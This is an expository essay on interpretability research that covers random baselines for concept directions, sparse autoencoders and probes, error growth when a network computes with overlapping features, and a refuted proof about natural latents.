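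A further experiment adds a direction of length 1 to the model's text vector and records how the log-odds between pairs of tokens change. The direction from plant to animal shifts the log-odds between plant and animal words by 5.1 on average, and between mammal and reptile words by −0.06, with a standard deviation of 1.2. The second result is ambiguous because, after whitening, any unrelated direction would give an average of 0 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4. The first is ambiguous too, because the same words determined the direction. Two categories of 100 arbitrary words each would give a shift of about 6.4, and two of 50 words, the smallest size allowed, about 9. Only the direction from scientist to contestant, with a shift of 14.4, is clearly beyond chance.

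The paper's most convincing evidence comes from held-out words. Park and colleagues computed each category's vector from 70% of its words and projected the other 30% onto it. The projections were near 1 with the real vectors and near 0 with the shuffled ones. Sibling categories such as mammal and bird also had similar vectors in the real data, but not after shuffling. Many categories therefore have their own direction, and related categories have similar directions. The evidence that the model represents hierarchy as right angles is much weaker.

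Both sides kept their positions. In a conference talk with the same title as the paper, Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) maintained the claims about polytopes and orthogonality and showed the shuffled comparison for cosine similarities. In their poster for the same conference, the critics say that random data give similar results.

Later work has moved away from exact right angles. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives hierarchical structure from how often words appear near each other. It predicts that the main axes of variation separate broad groups of words first and finer groups later, and finds this pattern both in word2vec, an older and simpler method for turning words into vectors, and in large language models. On this account, the hierarchy is real and robust but doesn't require perpendicular concept directions. *Linear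 Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out another limit of the original method, which can handle only single-token concepts and so excludes "Babe Ruth", for example.

### Clustering and the variance explained

Sparse autoencoders typically reproduce most of the variance in a model's activations, and researchers have taken this as a sign that activations are sums of a few features. Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher, tested this inference in a weekend experiment with a much cruder method, k-means clustering, which sorts activations into a fixed number of groups and replaces each activation with the centre of its group. This amounts to a sparse autoencoder that can use only one direction at a time.

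Heimersheim used activations from Pythia-70M, a small open model with 512 dimensions, and about 4,000 or 16,000 clusters, to match the autoencoders. He first reported that clustering explained up to 90% of the variance, which only autoencoders with more than 100 active directions could match. Another researcher tried to reproduce this and got 60%, or 72% with Heimersheim's formula for variance explained. That formula differed from the one behind the published autoencoder scores. With a common definition, clustering explained 72–87%, about as much as the basic autoencoders and less than the better ones, which often exceed 90%. Heimersheim corrected the post, kept the old figures in a comment, and concluded that the result was not evidence for or against sparse autoencoders.

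"Variance explained" has several definitions, which can give very different values for the same activations. Suppose one activation has a squared distance of 100 from the mean and a squared error of 10, while another has a squared distance of 1 and a squared error of 0.9. If we add up the errors and the distances before dividing, the variance explained is 1 − 10.9/101, or 89%. If we calculate it for each activation and then average, it is 50%.

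Heimersheim next clustered random data and got a tentative 70–85%, but had not checked the code and warned readers not to trust the number. If it were right, clustering would do almost as well on random data as on a language model.

The 70% figure can't be right for every kind of noise, by a known bound from rate–distortion theory, the theory of how well a code of a given length can describe random data. Naming one of 16,000 clusters takes 14 bits, which can explain at most 1 − 2^(−28/512), or 3.7%, of the variance of Gaussian noise spread evenly over 512 dimensions. Scoring the clusters on the same points that determined their centres would raise that percentage, but not close to 70%. For evenly spread noise, 70% is possible only in 16 or fewer dimensions.

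So either the random data were very uneven or the code had an error. The same bound suggests that the real activations vary mostly along a few directions, since clustering explains so much of their variance. A fair baseline would be noise with the same variances and correlations as the activations.

### Autoencoders on untrained models

We can also replace the model instead of the data. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of them (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). One version was the model before training. Another had all its weights redrawn at random with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and a third kept the trained token embeddings but had its other weights redrawn. As a control, they fed the trained model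 a new random vector for every token, so that no word had a consistent representation.

A language model then explained when each of 100 sampled autoencoder directions was active. In the main test, a language model was given passages with some tokens marked and judged from the explanation whether the direction was active on those tokens. The control scored close to chance, while the randomised models scored much like the trained one, especially at the larger sizes.

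Heap and colleagues suggest that text itself may explain this. Most words are rare, so the input is already sparse, and a random network may preserve that sparsity. A direction active only on the word "serendipitous" is easy to explain and needs no learned computation. So they also measured the entropy of each direction's activity across tokens. This entropy is zero for a direction active on a single token and 3 bits for one equally active on eight. In the trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract features. In the randomised models it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way.

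Other results are more favourable to autoencoders. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study of one-layer models in which explanation scores distinguished trained models from random ones, and another in which autoencoders extracted far more structure from trained chess models than from random ones. They also note that a randomly initialised network performs a simple computation, which an autoencoder might describe correctly. Their experiment shows that a high average score doesn't establish that a model has learned the features, but not that the features in trained models are artefacts.

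### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised the autoencoder. Besides the weak baseline whose directions could drift from their random starting points, they tested stricter versions with either the directions or the encoder (the part that decides when each direction is active) fixed at random values. These give a more mixed picture:

| Measure | Fully trained | Directions kept near random start | Directions fixed at random | Encoder fixed at random |
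|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Predicting a concept from one direction | 0.70 | not listed here | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Targeted edits | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

Full training has a clear advantage over random directions in variance explained and in targeted edits, but none in predicting a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, where guessing would score 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues say this is because, among tens of thousands of directions, some will correlate with almost any concept.

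Size also explains how fixed random directions can account for 58% of the variance. Suppose an activation points in a random direction in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, and we rebuild it from the best 160 of 73,728 random directions. A typical direction has a squared cosine of 1/2,304 with the activation, but the best 160 average about ten times that. Together they explain roughly 40% of the activation, even though it has no structure. Real activations are easier to rebuild because they vary more in some directions than in others.

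The same paper's tests on artificial data show that an autoencoder can find the true features, at least under ideal conditions. When every true feature was equally common, one of the four designs, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. The other designs recovered almost none (one found 3 of 3,200) while explaining about 67% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues call their work a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They write that a new design that clearly beats the random versions would provide stronger evidence of real feature learning.

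### Testing against random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions that responded to the people's emotions, because it tested thousands of places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the lesson to neural networks and proposes a general test: run the whole analysis on the trained network, then on B randomised networks, and compute

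p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks the smallest possible p is 1/21, just below the customary threshold of 0.05. With 100 it is about 0.01.

The paper tries this on probes, simple models trained to predict some property from a network's activations. In the first experiment, probes predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative from the activations of BERT, an older Google language model. Probes on every layer did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 randomly reinitialised networks. In the second experiment, probes predicted parts of speech, and only those on the middle layers beat the random networks.

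The third experiment repeated part of a well-known study that had found linear representations of places in language models. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. The token embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and they still explained 38% after passing through randomised layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones at first, and by the end of the network the difference was about 25 standard deviations. So the trained layers add spatial information, but much of what the probe uses was already in the embeddings. Only the layers were randomised. The embeddings came from training, so the model had learned the spatial information in them too.

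A layer can fail to beat random networks and still contain the information being tested for. The paper stresses that the outer layers in the second experiment may well contain information about parts of speech, because a random network passes on much of what is in its input. The baseline measures what training added to the layers, and it doesn't show whether the network uses the information.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also responds to the objection that researchers should improve their methods instead of adding statistics. It argues that many of the improvements so far, including random baselines, are statistical remedies introduced case by case. It answers concerns about compute by saying that some baselines, such as randomly rotating the activations, need no more than one extra run of the model. It exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses rather than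 test them.

### Similarity between models

Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. It holds that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge, even between image models and text models. The evidence is that similarity scores rise with model size. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that two features of larger models raise these scores even when the representations are unrelated.

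Two wide models can seem similar by chance. A popular score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs in one model with those in the other. It is 1 for a perfect match, but it can be well above 0 for unrelated models. For two unrelated sets of Gaussian vectors in d dimensions, with n inputs, the standard linear version gives about d/(n + d). With 1,000 inputs, that is 0.09 in 100 dimensions, 0.50 in 1,000 and 0.80 in 4,000. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so chance scores are lower in practice.

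A model's width has little effect on the chance level of similarity scores based on neighbours. For example, mutual nearest neighbours measures the share of each input's k closest inputs that two models have in common. For unrelated models and n inputs, this share averages k/(n − 1) whatever the width, which is about 1% with ten neighbours among 1,000 inputs.

Depth also raises the best match expected by chance, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers give 2,304.

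Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They randomly re-pair the inputs of the two models, so that a picture of a dog might go with a caption about a bridge, and search all the layers again for the best match. They repeat this many times and set a threshold c that unrelated models seldom exceed. A score T becomes (T − c)/(1 − c), or zero if T is below c. After this correction, the upward trend in CKA and other global scores largely disappeared. The similarity in which inputs were neighbours remained, but the distances to those neighbours did not match. They therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are close to which.

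You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, accept the correction but object to the conclusion. The scores that survived were local and ignored exact distances, while those that failed were global and depended on numerical similarities, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. They added a global score that ignores exact distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of links that connects all the inputs. It is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. With the same shuffling correction, this score also rose with model capacity.

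This weakens the restriction to local neighbourhoods, but the new score still partly measures whether the trees agree about nearest neighbours. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and at most two inputs can share such a link, so at least half of the tree's links are between nearest neighbours.

You et al. also made both scores sensitive to distance by giving each shared link a weight that falls as the models disagree about its length. The upward trend weakened as they made the weighting stricter, and they take this to show that distances converge much less than relations. The size of that difference depends on how strict the weighting is. If two models disagree by 10% about a distance, the link keeps 91% of its weight in the most tolerant setting they illustrate, but less than 0.01% in the middle setting, where even a 1% disagreement removes almost two-thirds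 of the weight. The flat trends at the strict end rule out near-exact agreement about distances, but models could still be converging on distances that are roughly the same.

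## How fast do errors grow when a network computes with overlapping features?

A network that only stores overlapping features makes an error once, when it reads them back. If it also computes with them, each layer's errors enter the next layer's calculations and can grow. Suppose we want to run T small networks, or circuits, each d neurons wide, inside one network that is D neurons wide. Each circuit can have its own neurons unless Td is greater than D, in which case the circuits have to share. Researchers call this computation in superposition. It can only work if the number of circuits active on any one input, z, is small. The first general argument that it works contained a mistake about how errors build up over several layers, although most of its conclusion survived.

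### An induction with a missing step

*Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) argues that a network with about zTn parameters, up to logarithmic factors, can run T circuits with n parameters each. The number of circuits would then grow with the number of weights rather than the number of neurons. If all layers have the same width, about D²/(zd²) circuits fit, so doubling the network's width D allows four times as many.

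Bushnaq and Mendel's argument, which they call a "sort-of" proof, uses induction over the layers. They assume that the activations at one layer are the correct values plus a small error, and try to show the same for the next layer. The input to a circuit in the next layer then has three parts: the correct value, interference from the other active circuits, and the error left over from the previous layer. They estimated the interference at about √(zT) · d/D times the signal, ignoring logarithms. They did not work out how the leftover error grows, and the induction fails without that.

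One reader asked why the single-layer estimate depends on T when only z circuits are active, wrote out the sum, and found the formula was right. In another comment on *Circuits in Superposition*, a reader confirmed the result for one layer but warned that "the noise grows too much from layer to layer".

Linda Linsefors and Lucius Bushnaq posted a sequel in June 2025 with a new construction and new error calculations. A note added to the top of the original post in August says that some of the post's mathematics was wrong, but that this hardly changed the high-level conclusions.

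### Three sources of error

The corrected construction divides the D neurons into d groups. Each circuit uses S neurons in every group, all with the same job, and the network reads the circuit's value by averaging them. Any two circuits share at most one neuron per group. The neurons are ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Linsefors and Bushnaq distinguish three errors:

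- **Overlap error** arises when an active circuit's signal leaks into circuits that share neurons with it. Two circuits share a neuron with probability S²d/D, and the leak is then 1/S of the signal, so the mean square of the leak is d/D whatever S is. With z active circuits, an idle circuit typically has an error of √(zd/D).
- **Propagation error** arises when errors from one layer leak between circuits in the next.
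- **Activation error** arises when noise turns a neuron on that should be off, or the reverse. It is negligible, because it either partly cancels the other two errors or is smaller than what their estimates already include.

Propagation error is the dangerous one. An idle circuit has no signal, but its weights are still in the network and pass on any noise it receives. If all T circuits have an error of size ε, together they add an error of about √(Td/D) · ε to any one circuit. Since Td is larger than D, the error would grow at every layer.

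The ReLUs prevent most of this growth. A neuron that serves only idle circuits receives nothing but noise. If the noise is small enough to leave its input below zero, the neuron outputs exactly zero and passes none of the noise on. With D = 1,000, d = 4 and S = 6, each active circuit uses 24 neurons, so two active circuits leave at least 952 of the 1,000 neurons silent. The other 48 have to pass on the signal, so they also pass on noise.

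Propagation error first appears in layer 2, so an experiment with a single computing layer can't detect it. The input can be arranged so that the circuits start without error, and layer 1 adds only overlap error. In layer 2, the overlap errors of all the idle circuits flow back into the active ones, which gives them an error of √(Td/D) · √(zd/D) = √(zT) · d/D. Each later layer adds a similar, independent amount, so the error grows with the square root of the number of layers instead of multiplying.

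### How many circuits fit

For the typical error to be small, zTd²/D² has to be small. For every circuit to work on every input, z²T log(T) d²/D² has to be small, because the worst of many random errors is larger than a typical one. Ignoring the logarithm, the limit is

T ≈ D²/(z²d²)

For D = 1,000, d = 4 and z = 2, this gives about 15,600 circuits, whereas giving each circuit its own neurons would allow 250. The next table shows the errors that the formulas predict for this network, as fractions of the signal.

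| Circuits | Growth per layer without silent neurons | Growth over three layers | Error in active circuits at layer 2, with silent neurons | At layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 557 | 1.5 times | 3.3 times | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| 2,050 | 2.9 times | 23 times | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| 15,625 | 7.9 times | 494 times | 0.71 | 1.41 |

At the limit of 15,600 circuits, the typical error in layer 2 is already 71% of the signal, so the construction fails at about that scale. Including the logarithm, by setting z²T log(T) d²/D² equal to 1, lowers the limit to about 2,050 circuits, and the worst error would still be about as large as the signal.

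Counting pairs of neurons leads to the same limit. In the worst case, an idle circuit shares a neuron with every active circuit, which gives it an error of z/S, so S has to be larger than z. No two circuits can share a pair of neurons in a group, and each group has D/d neurons, so at most (D/d)(D/d − 1)/(S(S − 1)) circuits fit. This is roughly D²/(d²S²), which is less than D²/(z²d²) when S is larger than z. In the example, S has to be at least 3, which allows at most 10,375 circuits even before we consider propagation error.

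The result also agrees with two limits that don't depend on this construction. The circuits have about Td² weights per layer and the large network has D², so T can't be much larger than D²/d², or 62,500 here, unless the circuits share weights. Adler and Shavit, in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that for a broad class of problems, computing m features takes at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons, so the number of features a network can compute grows no faster than roughly the square of its width.

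The number of features a layer can store, by contrast, grows exponentially with its width. By the sequel's estimate, a layer of 1,000 neurons can store about 1.5 million four-dimensional features with two active at a time, and a layer of 2,000 can store about 9 trillion. Doubling the width in this way raises the limit for computation only from 15,600 to 62,500. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats storing and computing as separate problems.

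### A network coded by hand

To make sure that the mathematics was right this time, Linsefors wrote the weights of a network by hand. Each circuit had to rotate a pair of numbers by its own fixed angle, five times in a row. This was a simple task, but getting it to work exposed several details that the theory had missed:

- The circuits that share neurons have to change from layer to layer. Otherwise, the idle circuits that pick up the most noise from an active circuit are also the ones that leak the most back into it. Linsefors and Bushnaq noticed this only when they wrote the code.
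- Idle circuits have to suppress small noise, but a rotation turns a small vector just as it turns a large one. Each circuit therefore needed an indicator α, equal to 1 when the circuit is active and 0 when it is idle.
- Active circuits must not amplify noise. The simplest way to pass on the indicator, ReLU(2α − 1), doubles any error at each layer, so an error of 0.01 becomes 0.32 after five layers. The final version, ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5), is flat around both 0 and 1. It takes two neurons to copy one yes-or-no value.
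- The theory assumed that the weights of different circuits were uncorrelated, but all the indicators use the same weights. The construction had to handle this common part separately. For one of the resulting error terms, the researchers guessed a formula and tested it by simulation, and found deviations of up to 50% when the errors were large.

The results appeared in a follow-up in December 2025. The main test had 557 circuits, the most that the method of assigning neurons allowed, in a network 1,000 neurons wide with d = 4 and S = 6. Counting pairs would allow up to 2,075 circuits. The correct vector has length 1, so an error of length 1 is no better than always guessing the average.

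| Active circuits | Average circuit better than guessing | All 557 circuits better than guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | first 4 of 5 rotations | first 2 |
| 2 | first 3 | first 1 |
| 3 | first 3 | none |

The error formulas worked well while errors were small but greatly underestimated them once they grew. With one active circuit, the follow-up's formula predicts a mean squared error of about 0.03 after the fifth rotation, but the measured error was at least 1.

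The formulas assume that neurons serving only idle circuits stay inactive, but in the experiment many turned on. Noise turned on some, and these let through more noise, which turned on others. The researchers call this a "seizure" and think it starts in the indicators of idle circuits.

The numbers make this plausible. An indicator passes on any error above 0.25. An idle circuit that shares one of its six neurons with an active circuit reads 1/6, or about 0.17, which is too small to be passed on. If it shares one neuron with each of two active circuits, it reads about 0.33 and begins to switch on. Any two circuits have about a 13% chance of sharing a neuron, so when two circuits are active, about ten of the 555 idle ones overlap with both from the first layer onwards.

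In the discussion of the post, one of the researchers replied that the framework works when Td²/D² is below 0.004, but that this allows little superposition in networks small enough for a laptop. It allows none in the experiment's network, where 0.004 corresponds to exactly 250 circuits, the number that fit on separate neurons. Sharing neurons helps within this range only if the network is more than 250 times as wide as each circuit.

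The test therefore supports the error formulas where errors are small, but not the claim that thousands of circuits fit into 1,000 neurons. Dedicated layers that clean up errors might help, but the researchers did not build any. *Ping pong computation in superposition* describes a construction that avoids error completely for D²/d² circuits when exactly one is active. It needs some extra layers and neurons, and does not directly extend to several active circuits.

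It is unclear how language models memorise so many facts if independent circuits take up so much of a network's capacity. The follow-up suggests that many of the circuits involved may be shallow, so errors have fewer layers in which to build up. It also suggests that facts with the same answer may use the same neurons. For example, "Paris" completes statements about both the Eiffel Tower and the capital of France. Bushnaq reports very early results from models such as GPT-2 Small, whose layers rarely seem to have more independent circuit pieces than neurons. If that is right, these models are far below the limit.

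### Did a trained network compute in superposition?

Hand-coded weights show what a network could do, but training may find a different solution. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, most of which are zero at any one time. The obvious strategy without superposition is to compute 50 of the functions exactly and ignore the other 50. When an input is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the mean square of its ReLU is 1/6, so ignoring half the functions gives a mean squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083, per feature. The trained network treated all 100 inputs alike and had an error of only about 0.06, so it seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons.

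Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the set-up. The network placed its 100 inputs along random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space, and a separate connection carried them past the neurons to the output. Interference between these directions made each input leak slightly into the outputs of the others. The neurons had to correct for this leakage, so their actual target was ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M describes the leakage.

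Bhagat and colleagues then varied M:

- When they removed it, the network no longer beat 0.083.
- When they increased it from zero, the error fell almost in proportion, up to a point.
- When they took a network trained with M and continued its training without M, the error rose at once to 0.083 or above.

The last experiment rules out the explanation that M merely helps training to find a good solution.

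Surprisingly, the additional task reduces the error. Bhagat and colleagues did not fully reverse-engineer the network, but they found that its neurons mostly use the 50 directions in which M is positive. A short calculation suggests why. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, so the linear part of the target is (½ + M)x. Without M, all 100 directions have a weight of ½. Adding M, with random directions in 1,000 dimensions, spreads the weights from about −0.2 to 1.0. Fifty neurons can then cover the directions with large weights, which reduces the error in the linear part by more than half.

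A commenter on the post tried to calculate when sharing neurons would be worthwhile, using the simpler problem of storing T features in D neurons and reading them back linearly, where each feature is active with probability p. The mean squared error is pT/(T + D) if all the features share the neurons at random, and p(1 − p)(T − D)/T if D of them have their own neurons and the rest are estimated by a constant. The commenter set these equal, obtained T²/D² = (p − 1)/p, and concluded that the two strategies have the same error at p = 0.2 when T = 100 and D = 50.

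But (p − 1)/p is negative for every probability below 1, so the two strategies never have equal error. Sharing neurons gives an error of 0.67p, compared with at most 0.5p for separate neurons. The mistaken value looked plausible because the networks trained with M change strategy between p = 0.05 and p = 0.2.

The corrected calculation explains why training without M led to separate neurons: in this simpler problem, they always give a lower squared error than sharing does. It also suggests changing how training measures error. One error of 1 and a hundred errors of 0.1 have the same sum of squares, but their fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.01. For a single active feature of strength 1, the fourth-power error is still 0.5 with separate neurons but only about 0.035 when features share neurons.

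Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) made this change in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, crediting it to a comment by Bushnaq. They removed the connection responsible for M and trained the network to minimise the fourth power of the error. The network then computed all 100 functions about equally well, and its loss was about 26 times lower than that of the best strategy without superposition. Every exponent they tried above 2 led to the same kind of solution, while squared error again led to separate neurons.

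The solution resembles the hand-made constructions. Each feature uses a "codeword" of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10–12 codewords. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activations onto the neurons of another feature with an equally long codeword, the network's strongest output was always the second feature. They also designed their own codewords and built networks from them with only three adjustable numbers. The best of these networks had a loss within 12% of the trained network's.

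This is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition in one layer. It does not show that a network can control errors over several layers, because a single layer has only overlap error. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) reports that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also perturbed the activations of large language models and found signs of error correction specific to individual features.

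### Dense circuits for AND

The theoretical constructions connect each circuit to only a few neurons. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, tested whether training produces the same pattern on the universal-AND problem, in which a network receives a list of yes-or-no inputs and outputs, for every pair, whether both are on. Newgas used a network with 100 inputs, which form 4,950 pairs, and 1,000 ReLU neurons, and turned on three inputs at a time.

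The trained network worked, but every neuron contributed to every output. Each neuron gave each input one of two weights, typically 0.1 for about three-quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. For any pair of inputs, the neurons then fall into four classes. If we add a constant of 0.05 and ignore the other inputs, their outputs are:

| Weights for the two inputs | Both off | Only the first on | Only the second on | Both on |
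|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.25 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| −0.25 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the top and bottom rows, subtracting the middle two and multiplying by 4 gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is exactly AND. The other inputs add noise, but averaging over the many neurons in each class removes most of it. The network learned this circuit even when it had enough neurons to give each pair of inputs its own neuron. When ten or more inputs were on at once, it started to learn cruder solutions, such as adding the two inputs and multiplying by 0.4.

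The network is too small to test the theory that its result seems to contradict. In the sparse construction that Newgas uses for comparison, a neuron connects to a given input with probability (log m)²/√D, where m is the number of inputs and D is the number of neurons. For 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, that probability is 0.67, so this construction would also be dense. With 100 inputs, the probability falls below 10% only when there are more than about 45,000 neurons.

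The network also has only one computing layer, so it receives no noise from an earlier one. In preliminary experiments by Linsefors, one-layer networks trained on clean inputs did not connect their circuits sparsely either. When she added noise to the inputs to imitate the errors of a previous layer, the trained networks connected each circuit to only a few neurons.

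## What happened when a numerical counterexample contradicted a finished proof?

Bushnaq and Mendel called their argument about circuits only a "sort-of" proof, and readers soon found the gap. In 2025 two alignment researchers, John Wentworth and David Lorell, published what looked like a finished proof of a different theorem, which was false. They also published a computer search that seemed to confirm it. They had seen numbers that contradicted the theorem and had blamed rounding errors. One of the two researchers who later refuted it also spent a day blaming rounding errors.

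### Natural latents

A latent is a hidden variable that a model uses to explain what it observes. Two models can make identical predictions with quite different latents, so it isn't obvious that one mind's concepts can be translated into another's, for example an AI's into a human's. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask which latents guarantee a translation. They consider two observed variables, X₁ and X₂, and call a latent Λ natural if it meets two conditions:

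- Mediation: once we know Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
- Redundancy: we can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

In a gas at equilibrium, the temperature is a natural latent for two widely separated regions. We can find it from either region, and once we know it, learning the details of one region doesn't help us predict the other. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if one agent's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent another agent could use to account for the link between two variables, X₁ and X₂. Only natural latents guarantee this, because the other agent might use X₁ or X₂ itself as its latent.

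The conditions rarely hold exactly, so the theory allows each to fail by a small KL divergence, ε. It also has two versions of redundancy. In the deterministic version, X₁ and X₂ must each almost determine Λ on their own. In the stochastic version, Λ may stay uncertain, but once we know either X₁ or X₂, the other must add little information about Λ.

Let X₁ and X₂ be two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin with unknown bias. Neither batch determines the bias to ten decimal places, so the bias is not a deterministic natural latent, but it is roughly a stochastic one. If every bias is equally likely at first, the second batch adds only about 0.35 nats (½ ln 2) of information about the bias beyond what the first provides, and longer batches hardly change this figure.

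Deterministic natural latents are easier to work with than stochastic ones. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that they are also general enough, meaning that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with errors of similar size. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof. In August they closed the bounty with their own proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. They had spent most of four months on the problem and expected almost all their later work on natural latents to build on the result.

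### The resampling theorem

The new proof relied on a theorem from an earlier post by Wentworth and Lorell, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. Suppose Λ meets both stochastic redundancy conditions to within ε, and we replace it with Λ′, a new value drawn from the distribution of Λ given X₂ alone. Λ′ is then independent of X₁ given X₂, so one of the conditions holds exactly. According to the theorem, the other still holds to within 9ε. This is intuitive, since nearly all the information about Λ in the observed variables is present in both of them, so X₂ should be enough to reproduce it.

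The larger proof needed that exact condition. It concerned latents whose errors could not be reduced further, and showed that their values fall into groups that a deterministic latent can label. This structure often did not appear in the numerical experiments that Wentworth and Lorell ran without an exact condition.

They proved the resampling theorem in three steps:

1. Replace Λ with a variable that equals Λ with probability z and is otherwise blank. This multiplies every error by z. If the theorem failed anywhere, it would therefore also fail for arbitrarily small errors, so it is enough to prove it for those.
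2. When the errors are small, replace each KL divergence with its second-order expansion, 2Σ(√P − √Q)², where P and Q are the two distributions.
3. This expression is a squared straight-line distance, apart from a constant factor. Three hops of length √ε cover a distance of at most 3√ε, and squaring that gives 9ε.

Wentworth and Lorell also had an optimiser search for the worst case. The largest error it found after resampling was about four times the sum of the two original errors. That corresponds to 8ε, just inside the proved limit, and they took it as a sign that the constant could be improved.

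### A ratio above 10

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had planned to try to win the bounty. When the proof appeared first, they decided to work through it and improve the constant. Before trying to prove a tighter bound, they looked for numerical support for one, but their program returned a case in which the error after resampling was more than ten times the larger of the two original errors.

When the numerical counterexample appeared, Harwood and Gillen had already checked the proof and felt sure of every step, so one of them spent a full day looking for a fault in the code. They went back to the proof only after recomputing the ratio with SymPy, a library for exact symbolic mathematics, and getting the same result. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), they recall finding the flaw after about 20 hours of work and spending several more days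 confirming it.

When they reported it under the original post, one of its authors replied that he and his co-author had found similar counterexamples, with nearly all the probability on one outcome, "but thought it was just numerical error". That was a plausible suspicion. One of the later counterexamples uses probabilities as small as 10⁻⁹¹, and ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about 16 digits, rounds 1 − 10⁻⁹¹ to 1. But neither author had checked by redoing the calculation exactly.

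### Why small errors were not enough

The flaw lies between the first two steps. A second-order expansion of the KL divergence is accurate when the ratio Q/P is close to 1 for every outcome. The blanking in the first step makes the errors small by making the informative outcomes rare under both P and Q, but it leaves Q/P unchanged for those outcomes.

Harwood and Gillen illustrated this with two outcomes, where P(0) = zp and Q(0) = zq. For small z, the two quantities are

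KL(P‖Q) ≈ z(p ln(p/q) − p + q)

expansion ≈ 2z(√p − √q)²

With p = 1 and q = 0.01, these come to 3.6z and 1.6z. Both go to zero with z, but the exact value is 2.19 times the expansion at z = 0.1 and 2.23 times at z = 0.001, and shrinking z further doesn't bring them closer. With q = 0.9, where the ratio is close to 1, the exact value and the expansion agree to within 2%.

The expansion keeps only the first two terms of the series for the logarithm of √Q/√P. When q/p is 0.01, the logarithm is ln 0.1, or −2.30, but the two terms give −0.9 − 0.405 = −1.31. Changing z can't improve the approximation because z cancels out of the ratio. The gap between the KL divergence and the expansion also has no upper limit. With q = 10⁻¹⁰, the KL divergence is 22z and the expansion is only 2z.

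The original authors missed this in their first reply. They argued that the neglected third-order term is multiplied by P, so it still goes to zero and need not be fatal. The term does go to zero, but the terms that the expansion keeps go to zero at the same rate. The authors were convinced after a few hours with the code and the algebra. Another commenter on the post had already been suspicious of the blanking step, saying it felt "like magic".

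### A counterexample to check by hand

A broken step invalidates a proof, but the theorem might still be true. Three yes-or-no variables are enough to show that this one isn't.

Let X₁ be on half the time. X₂ matches X₁, except that with a small probability b, X₂ is on while X₁ is off. Λ is on 1% of the time when X₁ is on and never when X₁ is off. Once we know X₁, we learn nothing more about Λ from X₂, so one redundancy error is zero. If we know only X₂, we are misled about Λ only in the rare cases where X₁ and X₂ differ, and the other error is about 0.01b.

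Now resample the ticket from X₂, so that it wins 1% of the time whenever X₂ is on. If we know that X₁ is off, a win seems almost impossible, with a chance of about 0.02b. But if X₂ turns out to be on, the chance jumps to 1%. The logarithm of that jump enters the error, which is now about 0.01b · ln(1/(2b)). The error has therefore grown by a factor of roughly ln(1/(2b)), which has no limit as b shrinks:

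| How often X₁ and X₂ differ | Error after resampling ÷ larger original error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.2 |
| 1 in a million | 13 |
| 1 in a trillion | 27 |

The theorem assumed that no probability is exactly zero, but we can replace the zeros here with positive numbers small enough to change the ratios as little as we like.

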